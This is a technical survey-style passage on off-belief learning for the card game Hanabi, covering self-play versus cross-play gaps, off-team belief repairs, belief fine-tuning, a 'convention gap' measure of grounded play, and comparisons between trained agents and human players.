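At level 1, Hu and colleagues' agents scored 20.92 points in self-play and 20.85 in cross-play, a gap of 0.3%. Exact calculation would give no gap, so the difference comes from errors in training.

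Small differences between methods need careful statistics. Five runs give 20 pairings if seat order counts, but each run appears in eight of them, so one unusual run affects many results. Forkel and colleagues point out that the usual error estimate ignores this. Their alternative uses new runs for every pairing, so ten independent measurements of a two-player method would take 20 runs. They kept the usual estimate when they compared Hanabi methods, partly because the extra runs would take more computation.

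The gap is most likely to grow at higher levels. In the pet game, Hu and colleagues' runs agreed at level 1 but began to diverge at later levels. They attribute the divergence to some situations being rare and to each level amplifying the noise from the one below.

The light signals show how easily this can happen. At level 1, Alice nearly always shows Bob the pet, so the level-2 belief about the light comes from the few games in which she used it. Bob prefers guessing to ending the game once he considers one animal more than 52.5% likely, because his expected score from guessing, 10p − 10(1 − p), is then greater than 0.5. If the belief is based on 100 games with the light on, chance will produce a split at least that uneven about 62% of the time. Bob then starts to guess, and Alice finds that using the light earns 10 points for that animal, while showing Bob the animal earns only 5. The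 two agents have then learned a private code, and agents in another run may learn the opposite one.

Hu and colleagues suggest a higher temperature or stronger regularisation, which discourages extreme solutions. A higher temperature makes Alice use the light more often, so the next level has more evidence that the light means nothing. In Hanabi, Cui and colleagues measured a gap of less than 0.5% at each of the first three levels of ordinary off-belief learning, but 0.9% at level 4 and 1.3% at level 5.

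### Later implementations

Hu and colleagues developed off-belief learning at Meta AI, which released the code and a public demonstration. Cui and colleagues extended this code to train all the levels at once, as in synchronous k-level training. Each policy depends on the belief model one level down, which depends on the policy at that level, so the belief models also keep changing during training.

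In November 2025, Forkel and colleagues replaced Q-learning with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which adjusts the probabilities of actions directly and uses a separate estimate of future reward to judge them. Their program collects 128 steps from each of 1,024 parallel games, learns from this batch four times and then discards it. They kept the belief network's design and the public-only memory. They trained level 1 for 10 billion steps. Each later level started from the previous level's weights and trained for 5 billion steps.

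Forkel and colleagues trained six levels for two players, and the gap at level 6 was only 0.2%. Runs therefore don't have to drift apart at high levels. But they changed the learning algorithm, the code and the training schedule together, so the result doesn't show which change kept the runs aligned.

In *The Yōkai Learning Environment*, Ruhdorfer, Bortoletto and colleagues (2026) describe what they believe is the first implementation of off-belief learning outside Hanabi. In Yōkai, players move face-down cards around a table to group them by colour, and each player has seen only some of the cards. The belief model predicts the colours of the whole layout, one card at a time. Each card has an identity number so that the model can track it as it moves. The version they tested has nine cards in three colours. The program fixes the colours of the cards a player has already seen and limits how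 often each colour can occur, so every sampled layout is consistent with what the player knows.

Off-belief learning is harder in Yokai than in Hanabi for two reasons. Hints in Yokai may be ambiguous or false, so they give the belief model less reliable evidence. Each turn also has four steps, so in a two-player game the copy has to run for eight steps to reach the same player's next turn, compared with two in Hanabi.

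The average self-play score rose from 4.0 at level 1 to 4.8 at level 5, while the cross-play score rose only from 2.3 to 2.5. By Cui and colleagues' measure, the gap between the two scores ranged from about 38% to 51% across the levels. Gaps this large suggest that the trained agents are far from the exact solution, even though Ruhdorfer and colleagues report that the policies and belief models had converged. They leave open why cross-play didn't improve as much.

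## Repairing belief models that meet unfamiliar play

A belief model's training games differ most from the games it is used on at level 1, where a model trained on random play generates hands for a policy that ends up scoring about 20 points. Any errors in those hands directly affect the policy's training targets.

The finished policy has a similar weakness. It was trained only in games with itself, so it can make poor moves in positions that an unfamiliar partner creates. In *Off-Team Learning*, Cui and colleagues propose a repair for each problem.

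Both problems are forms of covariate shift. Off-belief learning always interprets past actions as if the base policy had chosen them, so the correct belief for a given history stays the same, but the networks encounter different histories. Researchers can also train the networks on the unfamiliar games, but doing so naively changes the answers the networks learn.

### Off-team belief learning

In the first section's green hint example, the card was playable with probability 3/10 if the partner hinted at random and 9/16 if the partner favoured playable cards three to one. If level 1 favours playable cards to that degree, a belief model trained on its games, with the true hands as answers, would learn 9/16. This would describe those games more accurately than 3/10, but level 1 would then be learning from beliefs about its own habits, as in self-play, and private conventions could form.

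Off-team belief learning takes its positions from the new policy's games but generates the answers with the base policy. When Bob is about to act in a real game between two copies of the new policy, the program does the following:

1. The belief model draws a hand for Alice from her history so far.
2. The program copies the game and gives Alice this fictitious hand in the copy.
3. In the copy, the base policy chooses Bob's action.
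4. The program stores Alice's new history and her fictitious hand as a training example, then discards the copy.
5. In the real game, the new policy chooses Bob's action, and play continues.

If the base policy is random, Bob is equally likely to give the green hint in step 3 whether the card is a 1 or a 4. The card is therefore a 1 in about three in ten of the stored examples with that hint, whatever hints level 1 tends to give.

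The method relies on the belief model being right one turn earlier. Before anyone has acted, the model only has to match how the cards are dealt. If the hands it generates are right at one turn, the base policy's action produces correct examples for the next, so accuracy can spread forward through the game. Errors can spread the same way and bias the examples. Complete games played by the base policy don't have this bias, so Cui and colleagues use ordinary belief training in half of the games and the new procedure in the other half.

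The new policy and the belief model depend on each other for training, so Cui and colleagues train all the levels at once.

They describe the procedure as a rough heuristic that doesn't converge to the exact solution. One reason is that the base policy has to act in positions from another policy's games. A random policy can do this easily, but from level 2 onwards the base policy is a neural network, and its moves in unfamiliar positions may be unreliable. The base policy may also rarely make the moves that the new policy favours, so few training examples may show what follows from them.

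### Results with two lives

To test the repair, Cui and colleagues deliberately made the mismatch worse. They cut the lives from three to two, which widens the differences between levels in score and game length. In one version, the belief model could draw up to ten hands per turn, and the program used the first that was possible under the rules. In a harsher version, the model drew only one hand, and the program used it even if it was impossible. If a drawn card contradicted what the players publicly knew about it, the copy represented that knowledge as a row of zeros.

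In the harsher version, the original belief model drew a possible hand at only about 83% of steps while level 1 was training. With off-team belief learning, the rate stayed above 99.5%. The average cross-play scores were as follows, with the gap between self-play and cross-play in brackets:

| Level | Original, ten draws | Off-team belief learning, ten draws | Original, one unchecked draw | Off-team belief learning, one unchecked draw |
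|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.17 (0.84%) | 21.05 (0.05%) | 16.71 (1.56%) | 21.15 (0.09%) |
| 2 | 22.92 (2.18%) | 23.41 (0.56%) | 21.24 (4.28%) | 23.48 (0.38%) |
| 3 | 23.05 (3.27%) | 23.76 (0.46%) | 22.53 (4.43%) | 23.83 (0.33%) |

The largest improvement, from 16.7 to 21.2 points, came in a test designed to penalize bad draws. When the program could reject impossible hands, the improvement at level 1 was 0.9 points.

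In the harsher version, poor beliefs seem to reduce skill at first and compatibility later. At level 1, the original agents average only about 17.0 points in self-play, and agents from different runs coordinate fairly well but all play badly. By level 3, the original agents average 23.6 in self-play, close to the repaired agents' 23.9, but they lose a full point when paired with agents from other runs.

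The rate of possible hands doesn't show whether the repaired model gives them the right probabilities, and Cui and colleagues report no comparison with exact grounded beliefs.

### Off-team off-belief learning

The second repair trains the policy in games where the other player follows a different policy. On the learner's turns, the program runs the usual fictitious transition, in which the beliefs still assume the base policy and the learner's policy makes both moves in the copy. It computes no targets on the partner's turns.

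An ordinary Q-learner would learn something different from the same games. Suppose the red stack is at 2, all the others are lower, and no 3s are visible. The partner, Rank Bot, tells the learner that one of its cards is a 3. Rank Bot names ranks to signal playable cards, so an ordinary learner would find that playing the card nearly always works and would come to rely on that convention. In off-team off-belief learning with a random base policy, the card is a red 3 in only one copy out of five, so playing it usually fails.

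Rank Bot therefore affects which positions the agent practises, but not how the agent interprets hints. This keeps Rank Bot's conventions out of the policy. The agent can learn sensible moves for the positions Rank Bot creates, but it will still miss Rank Bot's signals.

Cui and colleagues first used the method to make agents from different runs more compatible. In standard three-life Hanabi, they trained each level in games with itself and with the levels directly above and below. In the fullest variant, they also trained the belief models on this wider range of games. The table gives cross-play scores, again with the gaps in brackets:

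| Level | Original | Off-team off-belief learning | With broader belief training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21.50 (0.42%) | 21.31 (0.19%) | 21.61 (0.32%) |
| 2 | 23.75 (0.46%) | 23.72 (0.17%) | 23.78 (0.21%) |
| 3 | 24.10 (0.41%) | 24.10 (0.17%) | 24.22 (0.17%) |
| 4 | 24.03 (0.91%) | 24.22 (0.21%) | 24.29 (0.16%) |
| 5 | 23.99 (1.28%) | 24.24 (0.12%) | 24.30 (0.16%) |

From level 3 to level 5, the original method's agents score slightly higher with copies of themselves (self-play), rising from about 24.2 to 24.3. Their score with agents from other runs (cross-play) slips from 24.10 to 23.99, though this drop is no larger than the standard error of 0.11. At level 5, the fullest variant scores about the same as the original in self-play, so almost all of its 0.3-point advantage in cross-play comes from better compatibility between agents from different runs.

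Wolski and colleagues list this work among several studies that never varied the implementation. There may also be other ways to keep high levels aligned, since Forkel and colleagues had a similarly small gap at level 6 without the repair.

### Practising on a partner's recorded games

Cui and colleagues also tested whether a small sample of an unfamiliar partner's games could prepare an agent to play with that partner. They recorded 3,200 games each by Rank Bot and by Clone Bot, which imitates human players. They then trained new policies with the belief model from level 3 of ordinary off-belief learning, taking half of the training games from one bot's recordings. They compared these policies with an ordinary level-4 agent.

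| Agent | Cross-play | With Rank Bot | With Clone Bot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary level 4 | 23.66 | 14.47 ± 0.67 | 16.19 ± 0.21 |
| Trained on Rank Bot's games | 23.59 | 15.66 ± 0.56 | 16.36 ± 0.23 |
| Trained on Clone Bot's games | 23.54 | 14.33 ± 0.63 | 16.64 ± 0.20 |

Each agent improved most with the partner whose games it had seen, by 1.2 points with Rank Bot and about 0.5 with Clone Bot, and lost very little in cross-play. Both improvements are about one and a half times their standard error, so they could be due to chance. They are also small compared with the gap of seven to nine points between these scores and the cross-play scores.

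The new agents bombed out less often. The number of games in which the off-belief agent played the fatal card fell from 1,619 to 1,208 with Rank Bot and from 663 to 473 with Clone Bot. But its partner played the fatal card far more often than it did. When paired with the ordinary agent, Rank Bot played it in 77% of bomb-outs and Clone Bot in 89%.

Clone Bot also played the fatal card in 715 fewer games, compared with 190 fewer for the agent itself. The new agents may have given hints that misled Clone Bot less often, or avoided positions that it handles badly, but the counts aren't enough to tell which.

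### Fine-tuning beliefs during a game

Off-team belief learning resembles belief fine-tuning, a slightly earlier technique that Sokota, Hu and colleagues (2022) developed in *A Fine-Tuning Approach to Belief State Modeling* for agents that use search. These agents simulate the results of different actions before choosing one. Search changes how they play, so their games will contain histories unfamiliar to a belief model trained on games played without search.

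Belief fine-tuning adjusts the belief model during the game. At each turn, the program draws possible states from the current model, advances them one step using the players' actual policies, and trains the model on the results before the next turn. Off-team belief learning builds its examples the same way but advances the states with the base policy. Fine-tuning to the players' actual policies would undo off-belief learning, because the beliefs would again include the partner's reasons for acting.

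Sokota and colleagues measured the improvement by cross-entropy per card, where lower is better. When one Hanabi player used search and the partner didn't, fine-tuning reduced it from 1.52 to 1.39. When both used search, it fell from 1.81 to 1.62. In that case the meaning of the players' hints had also changed, because their policies had changed. With this kind of change, called concept shift, the model has to learn new answers as well as practice on new inputs. Fine-tuning helped even when neither player used search, reducing cross-entropy from 1.67 to 1.58, probably because the network could use its capacity for the current position.

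Better beliefs also led to better play. In standard Hanabi, the team averaged 24.23 points without search. Search by both players raised this to 24.35 with the ordinary belief model, 24.58 with fine-tuning and 24.62 with exact beliefs. In a version with seven cards per hand and four hint tokens, exact beliefs were impractical to compute. Search with the ordinary model scored 23.71, hardly better than the 23.67 without search, while fine-tuning raised the score to 24.18. Without fine-tuning, the program greatly overestimated how much its search helped.

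These experiments used 10,000 training steps per decision, although a further test found little benefit beyond 1,000. Belief fine-tuning also requires a simulator and access to every player's policy, and a stranger's policy is not available. The agents on each team had trained together, so the scores do not measure play with new partners.

### Other ways to handle unfamiliar play

Another approach is to stop the agent from straying far from the games its belief model knows. Sokota, Farina and colleagues (2023), in *The Update-Equivalence Framework for Decision-Time Planning*, use a search method that adjusts the original policy π only slightly:

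π_new(a) ∝ π(a) × exp(η q(a))

Here q(a) is the estimated value of action a, and η controls how far the new policy can move. In a cooperative game, a small enough η provably never lowers the expected score if the original policy gives every action a nonzero probability and the values are exact. In Hanabi, the method matched or beat earlier search methods in about a hundredth of the search time.

*Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* describes Ataraxos, a program that trains its belief network only on games played by its own final policy. To help the network handle unfamiliar opponents, training uses dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network. Ataraxos beat the most successful human player of the board game Stratego by 15 wins to 1, with 4 draws. In a separate test, search with the learned beliefs was rated 2218, compared with 2148 when the beliefs assumed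 random play and 2095 without search. The margins of error of the two search ratings overlap, so the learned beliefs may have added little. Wrong beliefs also matter less in Stratego than in Hanabi, because a strong Stratego strategy can win even if the program misjudges why its opponent moved a piece, while a misread hint in Hanabi can make the whole team lose.

A belief model can also learn to recognise conventions instead of ignoring them. In *Generalized Beliefs for Cooperative AI*, Muglich, Zintgraf and colleagues (2022) trained one model on the games of six different Hanabi agents. They then trained a new agent to play well with all six, using the belief model's internal summary of the game as an extra input. With unseen partners trained by the self-play method SAD, this input raised the average score from 10.3 to 12.4, which is still only about half of what SAD agents score with the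 partners they trained with. With unseen Other-Play partners, the score rose from 17.5 to 18.3, which was not quite significant at the 5% level. A belief model trained only on SAD agents also raised the score with Other-Play partners, from 17.5 to 18.1, so some of what it learned carried over to partners with quite different conventions.

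## Adding levels and checking how grounded the play is

When a sensible partner picks one hint out of ten, the choice is evidence about the hidden cards, but a grounded agent trained at level 1 of off-belief learning ignores it. Hu and colleagues recover this information one step at a time by using each level as the base policy for the next. Play becomes less grounded with each level, so designers also need a way to measure how much an agent relies on conventions.

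### How useful hints turn into signals

A level-2 agent assumes that level 1 chose every past action. Level 1 has no private code, but its choice of hints depends on its partner's cards. Hu and colleagues found that when a card needs two hints, level 1 starts with the one that gives the partner the better chance of having a playable card.

Suppose Bob holds a blue 4 and the blue stack is at 3. The spare blue 1s, 2s and 3s are all in the discard pile, no other stack is at 3, and Bob can see no 4s and no blue 5. If Alice names the colour and the hint touches only this card, Bob knows it is one of the two blue 4s or the blue 5, so it has a 2/3 chance of being playable. If she names the rank, the card is equally likely to be any of the five colours, so the chance is only 1/5. A level-1 Alice therefore names the colour first. With a 1 at the start of the game, she would name the rank first, because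 any 1 is playable then.

Level 2's belief model learns these habits from level 1's games. Alice would have had less reason to point at the blue 5, so a level-2 Bob gives the blue 4 a probability above 2/3. If she passes up a move that looks good from what he can see, he can also infer that she probably sees a reason against it.

The signals grow stronger from level to level. In the green hint example, a hint from a partner who favours playable cards three to one raises the probability that the card is playable from 3/10 to 9/16, or about 56%. If level 1 hints this way, level 2 plays the hinted cards more often and has more reason to save colour hints for playable cards. If level 2 favours playable cards nine to one, the probability at level 3 is 27/34, or about 79%.

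These signals are conventions, but unlike the codes that self-play produces, they follow from the game's rules and a random starting policy. Separate runs should therefore learn the same signals, apart from training errors.

### Two meanings of "level"

In k-level training, a level-3 agent learns with a partner who plays at level 2 throughout the game. A level-3 off-belief agent interprets past actions as level-2 play but expects its partner to play at level 3 from now on.

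The off-belief level counts steps of inference about hidden information rather than steps towards competent play. If the players take turns and can see everything, there is nothing to infer, so the first off-belief level is optimal. In contrast, a cognitive hierarchy generally needs as many levels as the game has moves, according to Hu and colleagues.

### Where to stop

Hu and colleagues trained four levels, which averaged 20.92, 23.41, 23.93 and 24.10 points in self-play. The second level adds about 2.5 points, the third 0.5 and the fourth 0.2. The improvement theorem is a reason to expect that scores won't fall from one level to the next, but it doesn't determine how quickly the gains shrink.

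Adding a level requires training another belief model and policy, and separate runs may diverge, so a small gain may not justify it. The best level also depends on the partner. Scores with Rank Bot peak at level 2, while scores with Color Bot are still rising at level 4.

Two designers might also stop at different levels. Fukushima and Puphal paired agents from five levels, including a fifth that Hu and colleagues released but did not report. Level-2 and level-5 agents averaged 22.8 points together, not far below the 23.4 that two level-2 agents score. Level-1 and level-5 agents averaged only 18.6, less than two level-1 agents score together. Level-5 agents tend to treat a colour hint as a signal to play, but level-1 agents also name colours for other reasons. In one set of these games, 13.3% of the level-5 agent's plays straight after a colour hint from a level-1 agent failed, compared with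 0.8% when both players were at level 5.

If designers all choose level 2 or higher, it therefore matters little whether they choose the same level. The choice between level 1 and a higher level matters much more.

### What players know about the cards they play

Hu and colleagues checked how grounded their agents' play was by recording what hints or card counting had revealed about each card before an agent played it. At level 1, both the colour and the rank were known for more than 60% of the cards played, and only the rank for roughly another 28%.

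Playing a partly known card can still be grounded. Any 1 is safe at the start of the game. If the red and green stacks are both at 2, a card that must be a red 3 or a green 3 is safe too. A grounded player may also take a risk when the odds are good and the team has lives to spare.

Level 1 sometimes plays a card it has no information about. It gives so many hints that hint tokens often run short, and late in the game a newly drawn card may have a fair chance of being playable. It stops making these blind plays once the team is down to its last life.

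At higher levels, the share of played cards that are fully known falls, and the partly known ones are split about evenly between those with a known colour and those with a known rank. Clone Bot, which imitates people, has a similar pattern. Agents trained with the self-play method SAD play many cards without knowing either attribute, yet they score about 24 points with their training partners, so they must be using a code.

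This test doesn't measure risk. A card known only to be a 3 is certain to fit if every stack is at 2, and will probably fail if only one is. To tell grounded plays from conventional ones, researchers need the exact probability that each card fits.

### The convention gap

Fukushima and colleagues calculated that probability in September 2026. For every card a player plays, their program lists the hands that fit all the hints and visible cards, and weights each by the number of ways the unseen cards could form it. The literal risk is the share of this weight in which the chosen card fails. The convention gap is the average literal risk minus the failure rate that actually occurred:

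gap = (1/N) Σ p_i − (1/N) Σ y_i

Here N is the number of plays, p_i is the literal risk of play i, and y_i is 1 if the play failed and 0 if it succeeded.

In the first section's example, a card was narrowed to red or blue and to ranks 2 to 5. Three of the eight possibilities were playable, so the literal risk is 5/8. If players made eight such plays and only two failed, the gap would be 5/8 − 2/8, or 37.5 percentage points.

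The program considers the whole hand at once because a hint about one card can rule out possibilities for another. Treating each card separately would raise the gap for human pairs from 26.2 to 28.2 percentage points.

Fukushima and colleagues prove that the gap approaches zero over many games if three conditions hold:

- The shuffle is fair.
- The partner's choices depend on the hidden cards only through what those choices literally reveal.
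- The player acts only on what the game has revealed.

Under these conditions, the partner's actions are equally likely under every deck order that fits what the player has seen, so they give no reason to favour one order over another. The literal risk is therefore the true probability of failure. This holds however the player selects cards, so even a reckless player has a gap of zero in the long run.

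### What a gap does not prove

If the shuffle is fair and the player has no outside information, a nonzero gap means that the partner's choices conveyed more than their literal content, but it doesn't prove that the two players share a convention. In one simulation, a program that always played the newest card its partner had just pointed to had a gap of 15.5 percentage points, even though it followed a fixed rule and drew no inferences. Its partner was a rule-based program that tended to hint at playable cards.

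A gap near zero can also be misleading. When level 1 played in the first seat with level 5, the gap on level 1's own plays was only 0.1 percentage points. Cards that no hint had touched failed 19.5 percentage points more often than their literal risk, while cards that one hint had touched failed 2.5 points less often. These differences cancelled out because the first group was much smaller. A player who plays only cards that are certain to fit also has a gap of zero, whatever the partner's hints convey. When Fukushima and colleagues paired GPT-5.4 with a rule-based partner, about 96% of its plays were certain to fit, so its small gap is almost no evidence about how it interprets hints.

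A larger gap is also not always better. A player can have a large gap because it takes many risks that usually succeed, and still lose more lives than a cautious player.

### The gap at each off-belief level

Fukushima and colleagues ran 1,000 self-play games for each of the five levels:

| Level | Average literal risk | Actual failure rate | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.8% | 6.3% | +1.6 |
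| 2 | 15.4% | 3.0% | +12.4 |
| 3 | 19.1% | 2.2% | +16.9 |
| 4 | 22.3% | 2.5% | +19.9 |
| 5 | 24.1% | 2.4% | +21.7 |

Agents trained at higher levels play cards that look riskier on the literal reading, but they fail less often than the level 1 agent. The table is based on one trained agent per level. Fukushima and Puphal later tested five agents at each level from 2 to 5, and the order was the same in all five sets.

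Level 1's gap is small but not zero, and theory doesn't require it to be zero. Level 1 interprets hints as if they came from a random partner, but in these games they come from another level-1 agent, which prefers to point at useful cards. Level 1 also doesn't take into account that such a partner tends to leave unplayable cards untouched, so when it plays a card that no hint has touched, the card fails 11.7 percentage points more often than its literal risk. Level 1's gap was about the same, at 1.2 percentage points, when it played with agents from other runs, so private codes are an unlikely explanation.

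Most of the increase comes from the rule that a colour hint means "play this card". Fukushima and Puphal found that 40.4% of level 5's plays are of a card whose colour the partner has just named, up from 18.1% at level 1. At level 5 these plays have an average literal risk of 41.1% but fail only 0.8% of the time, and they account for three-quarters of the total gap. Hu and colleagues had traced this kind of signal back to level 1's habits.

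The hint's meaning doesn't depend on playing the card at once. The gap was even larger, at about 62 percentage points, for cards that level 5 knew only by colour and held for at least one more turn. Either the original hint or the lack of a later warning could explain this, and the gap doesn't show which.

### Taking conventions away

A convention can contribute a lot to the gap and still be easy to replace. To measure how much the agents need particular conventions, Fukushima and Puphal removed certain plays from level 5's options and made it take its next-best action.

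When neither agent could respond immediately to a colour hint by playing the card, the average score fell from 24.1 to 22.1. Many of the blocked plays came a turn later. When the agents could never play a card that they knew only from colour hints, the score fell by 5.8 points.

The researchers then divided plays into narrower situations and blocked the eight that contributed most to the gap. Blocking them one at a time lowered the score by a total of 0.77 points, while blocking them all at once lowered it by 1.84. Because blocking any frequent play disrupts a game, the researchers also blocked plays at random. Blocking the most important single situation lowered the score by 0.39 points, and blocking the same number of random plays lowered it by 0.27, so most of that drop was unrelated to lost meaning.

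Fukushima and Puphal explain the larger joint loss by substitution: agents that can't use one signal convey the same information in another way, until the alternatives are blocked too. This is plausible because the delayed plays show such a shift directly. But general disruption may also grow faster than the number of blocked plays, and no random test blocked as many plays as the eight situations combined. The agents also couldn't retrain, and would probably lose less if they could.

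### Gaps in human play

Fukushima and colleagues applied the same measure to 425 two-player games between people on the website hanab.live. The cards people played had an average literal risk of 31.4% but failed only 5.3% of the time, a gap of 26.2 percentage points. That gap is larger than at any off-belief level, although level 5 averages 24.2 points per game, compared with 18.5 for people.

People also chose well among their own cards. If they had instead played the card with the lowest literal risk on the same turns, 15.6% of those plays would have failed. This suggests that they used information beyond the literal content of the hints, though the game logs can't rule out chat or other outside information.

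These players are not typical, because the hanab.live community publishes and teaches a system of conventions that many of them already know when they first play together. Even pairs who were nearly strangers in the sample had a gap of 22.1 percentage points. These players seem to coordinate because they learned the same conventions elsewhere, unlike level-1 agents from separate runs, which coordinate without a prior agreement about what hints mean.

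The gap also depends on the partner. Fukushima and colleagues analysed 2,040 games that Eger, Martens and Alfaro Cordoba recorded for a 2017 study. In each game, a person played with one of three rule-based programs, assigned at random. Outer gives hints that add information. Intentional chooses hints to prompt a particular action from the person. Full does the same and also treats the hints it receives as instructions.

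| AI partner | Literal risk of people's plays | Failure rate | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 38.5% | 14.4% | +24.1 |
| Intentional | 37.9% | 17.6% | +20.2 |
| Outer | 40.6% | 34.4% | +6.2 |

People took similar literal risks with all three partners but failed more than twice as often with Outer as with Full. Two participants made 53% of the plays, but the difference doesn't depend on them. All 22 people who played at least three games with both Full and Outer had a larger gap between literal risk and failure rate with Full than with Outer.

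The comparison doesn't prove that people recognised the intentions behind the hints. Of the cards that Full and Intentional pointed to, 57% and 59% were playable, compared with 44% for Outer, so a person who played every hinted card without thinking about the reason would also have done better with Full and Intentional.

### Which conventions people and agents share

Fukushima and Puphal compared people with the off-belief levels in 21 situations, defined mainly by what the partner had just done and what the player knew about the card. In 11 of these, the human gap was larger than the gap at any level. In the other ten, people differed from level 1 by an average of 15.9 percentage points and from level 2 by 4.1. They were 2.4 points closer to level 5 than to level 2, but the 95% interval ran from −0.6 to 3.5, so the data don't establish that difference.

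The comparison leaves out situations in which people exceed all the agents, so the ten it includes are partly selected for similarity. Some of the ten also involve fully identified cards, for which everyone's gap is zero by definition. The result therefore supports only the limited conclusion that, where people and agents use similar signals, levels above 2 make the agents little more like people.

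The largest differences are in plays that follow a hint about another card. Hanabi players call the best-known convention of this kind a finesse. *Self-Explaining Deviations for Coordination* (2022) describes the standard version for three or more players. The first player gives the third a hint that normally means "play this card", although the card doesn't fit yet. The second player realises that the hint makes sense only if their own newest card is the missing one, and plays it without any hint about it. The third player's card then fits, so one hint leads to two successful plays. In the two-player system taught on hanab.live, a hint about one card can also mean that the partner should play another from an agreed position in their hand.

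Fukushima and Puphal found 193 plays in which a person played an unhinted card right after a colour hint about a different card. Their average literal risk was 69.6%, but only 5.7% failed. Plays after a colour hint about another card made up 2.6% of human plays and 0.3% of level 5's. The human gap for these plays was 61.3 percentage points, compared with 13.7 for level 5.

The researchers suggest that a hierarchy whose beliefs rest on a fixed base policy may be unable to express such a hint. That may be too strong, since each level can learn any regularity in the play of the level below. But level 1 is an unhelpful starting point because it hints at the cards it wants its partner to play, so level 2 learns that untouched cards are, if anything, less likely to be playable. Later levels build on that inference, but a finesse requires the partner to infer that an untouched card is playable.

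A second collection, released by Dizdarević and colleagues, has almost the same pattern of gaps across situations and an overall gap of 27.6 percentage points. It shares no games with the first, so it confirms the result for these players. But both collections come from the same website and community, so they don't show whether the result holds for people who haven't learned that community's system.

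Behavioural clones can lose the distinctively human part of this pattern. Fukushima and Puphal trained a clone on 1,700 human games, and it learned to play cards that had just received a colour hint about as reliably as level 5. However, its gap after colour hints about other cards was −5.7 percentage points. A clone trained on the same amount of level-5 play kept most of the level-5 pattern, so cloning can copy common conventions from this much data. Larger human datasets might also capture rare conventions.

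### Is the difference one of reasoning depth?

Fukushima and Puphal tested whether a gap above level 5 means that people reason more than five steps ahead, which would conflict with the one to three steps usually found in guessing games. In an analysis they had specified in advance, they tried to reproduce the human pattern as a mixture of the five levels, weighted by a Poisson distribution whose parameter τ represented the typical depth of reasoning.

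The fit did not settle on a depth, as the estimate of τ reached 8, the highest value allowed, in all 2,000 resamplings of the data. A second model fitted much better by adding a constant 14.3 percentage points to the human gap in every situation where people exceeded all five levels. Some of that improvement was inevitable, because the researchers had chosen those situations by looking at where people did better. But the first model's failure is still informative, because no mixture of the levels can match a gap that is larger than all of them.

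The levels are also a poor measure of how deeply people reason. An off-belief agent does its recursive reasoning during training and doesn't repeat it during play. Similarly, someone who has learned the finesse can apply it as a rule, even if other players needed several steps of reasoning to invent it.

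## Comparing methods by cross-play

Researchers use the convention gap to help judge how grounded an agent's play is, and cross-play to measure how well it scores with partners it has never played with. In 2021, off-belief learning had the best cross-play scores in Hanabi. Simpler methods have since caught up, so those scores alone are no longer enough to argue for grounding.

### How researchers run the test

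Researchers train one method several times from different random seeds and record the score for each pairing of the resulting agents in a square table. The row shows which run's agent plays in the first seat, and the column shows which plays in the second. The diagonal cells hold self-play scores, and the other cells hold cross-play scores.

In the off-belief learning paper, Hu and colleagues used five runs per method and 5,000 games per evaluation. Over that many games, luck in the deal has little effect on the average score. If a team's score typically varies by 2 points from game to game, the average has a standard error of 2/√5000, or about 0.03. Differences between training runs usually matter more, and playing extra games doesn't reduce them. Forkel and colleagues can play 5,000 games in about a quarter of a second, but one training run takes more than 40 hours. Studies therefore play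 thousands of games with only a handful of agents.

The published standard errors for cross-play are probably too small because they ignore the overlap between pairings. In a three-player test with ten runs, Hu and colleagues give a standard error of 0.04 for the self-play score of off-belief level 4 and 0.01 for its cross-play score. Both figures come from the same ten agents, which can form 120 different but overlapping teams of three.

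### The scores of 2021

The scores in this table are from 2021 and are for two-player Hanabi. The k-level rows come from Cui and colleagues, and the others from Hu and colleagues. SyKLRBR is the synchronous hierarchy with an extra agent trained as a best response to all its levels.

| Method | Self-play | Cross-play | With Rank Bot | With Color Bot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other-Play | 24.14 ± 0.03 | 21.77 ± 0.68 | 22.81 ± 0.87 | 4.05 ± 0.37 |
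| Sequential k-level, level 5 | 16.97 ± 1.19 | 17.17 ± 0.98 | 12.36 or 14.80 | 14.80 or 12.36 |
| Synchronous k-level, level 5 | 22.29 ± 0.08 | 22.14 ± 0.12 | 15.90 ± 0.30 | 17.21 ± 0.86 |
| SyKLRBR | 23.40 ± 0.07 | 23.29 ± 0.05 | 17.01 ± 0.45 | 17.62 ± 0.69 |
| Off-belief level 1 | 20.92 ± 0.07 | 20.85 ± 0.03 | 10.83 ± 0.26 | 13.21 ± 0.34 |
| Off-belief level 2 | 23.41 ± 0.03 | 23.24 ± 0.03 | 15.99 ± 0.30 | 18.74 ± 0.46 |
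| Off-belief level 3 | 23.93 ± 0.01 | 23.68 ± 0.05 | 15.61 ± 0.34 | 20.68 ± 0.44 |
| Off-belief level 4 | 24.10 ± 0.01 | 23.76 ± 0.06 | 14.46 ± 0.59 | 21.78 ± 0.42 |

The two papers report the same two scores for the sequential k-level agents, 14.80 and 12.36, but Hu and colleagues list the higher one for Rank Bot and Cui and colleagues list it for Color Bot. Neither paper explains the difference. If the mistake is in Cui and colleagues' paper, it could also affect their other two k-level rows, so the comparisons below are limited to those that hold even if the labels are swapped.

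Off-belief level 4 has the highest cross-play score, and SyKLRBR does about as well as off-belief level 2. Other-Play has the highest self-play score, but its score drops by 2.4 points in cross-play, compared with 0.3 for off-belief level 4. Other-Play's large standard error of 0.68 suggests that some pairs of its agents coordinate much better than others.

Rank Bot and Color Bot test whether an agent can work with a partner whose conventions it did not help form. Hu and colleagues picked Rank Bot at random from their five Other-Play runs, so Other-Play's score of 22.81 with it is almost a second cross-play score. Color Bot was harder to produce, since only one of the twelve Other-Play runs in the 2020 study relied on colour hints. Hu and colleagues gave it an extra reward for colour hints, which they withdrew halfway through training. They also hid the field that records the last action,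 which made the results more consistent.

Other-Play agents average only 4.05 points with Color Bot. Their cross-play score is fairly high because most training runs happen to converge on rank hints, not because the agents can play well with unfamiliar partners in general.

The off-belief agents have a milder form of the same problem. From level 2 to level 4, they gain 3.0 points with Color Bot and lose 1.5 with Rank Bot. Higher levels increasingly treat a colour hint as a signal to play the card, which helps with Color Bot but hurts with Rank Bot. SyKLRBR scores higher than off-belief level 4 with Rank Bot and lower with Color Bot, and its two scores are almost equal.

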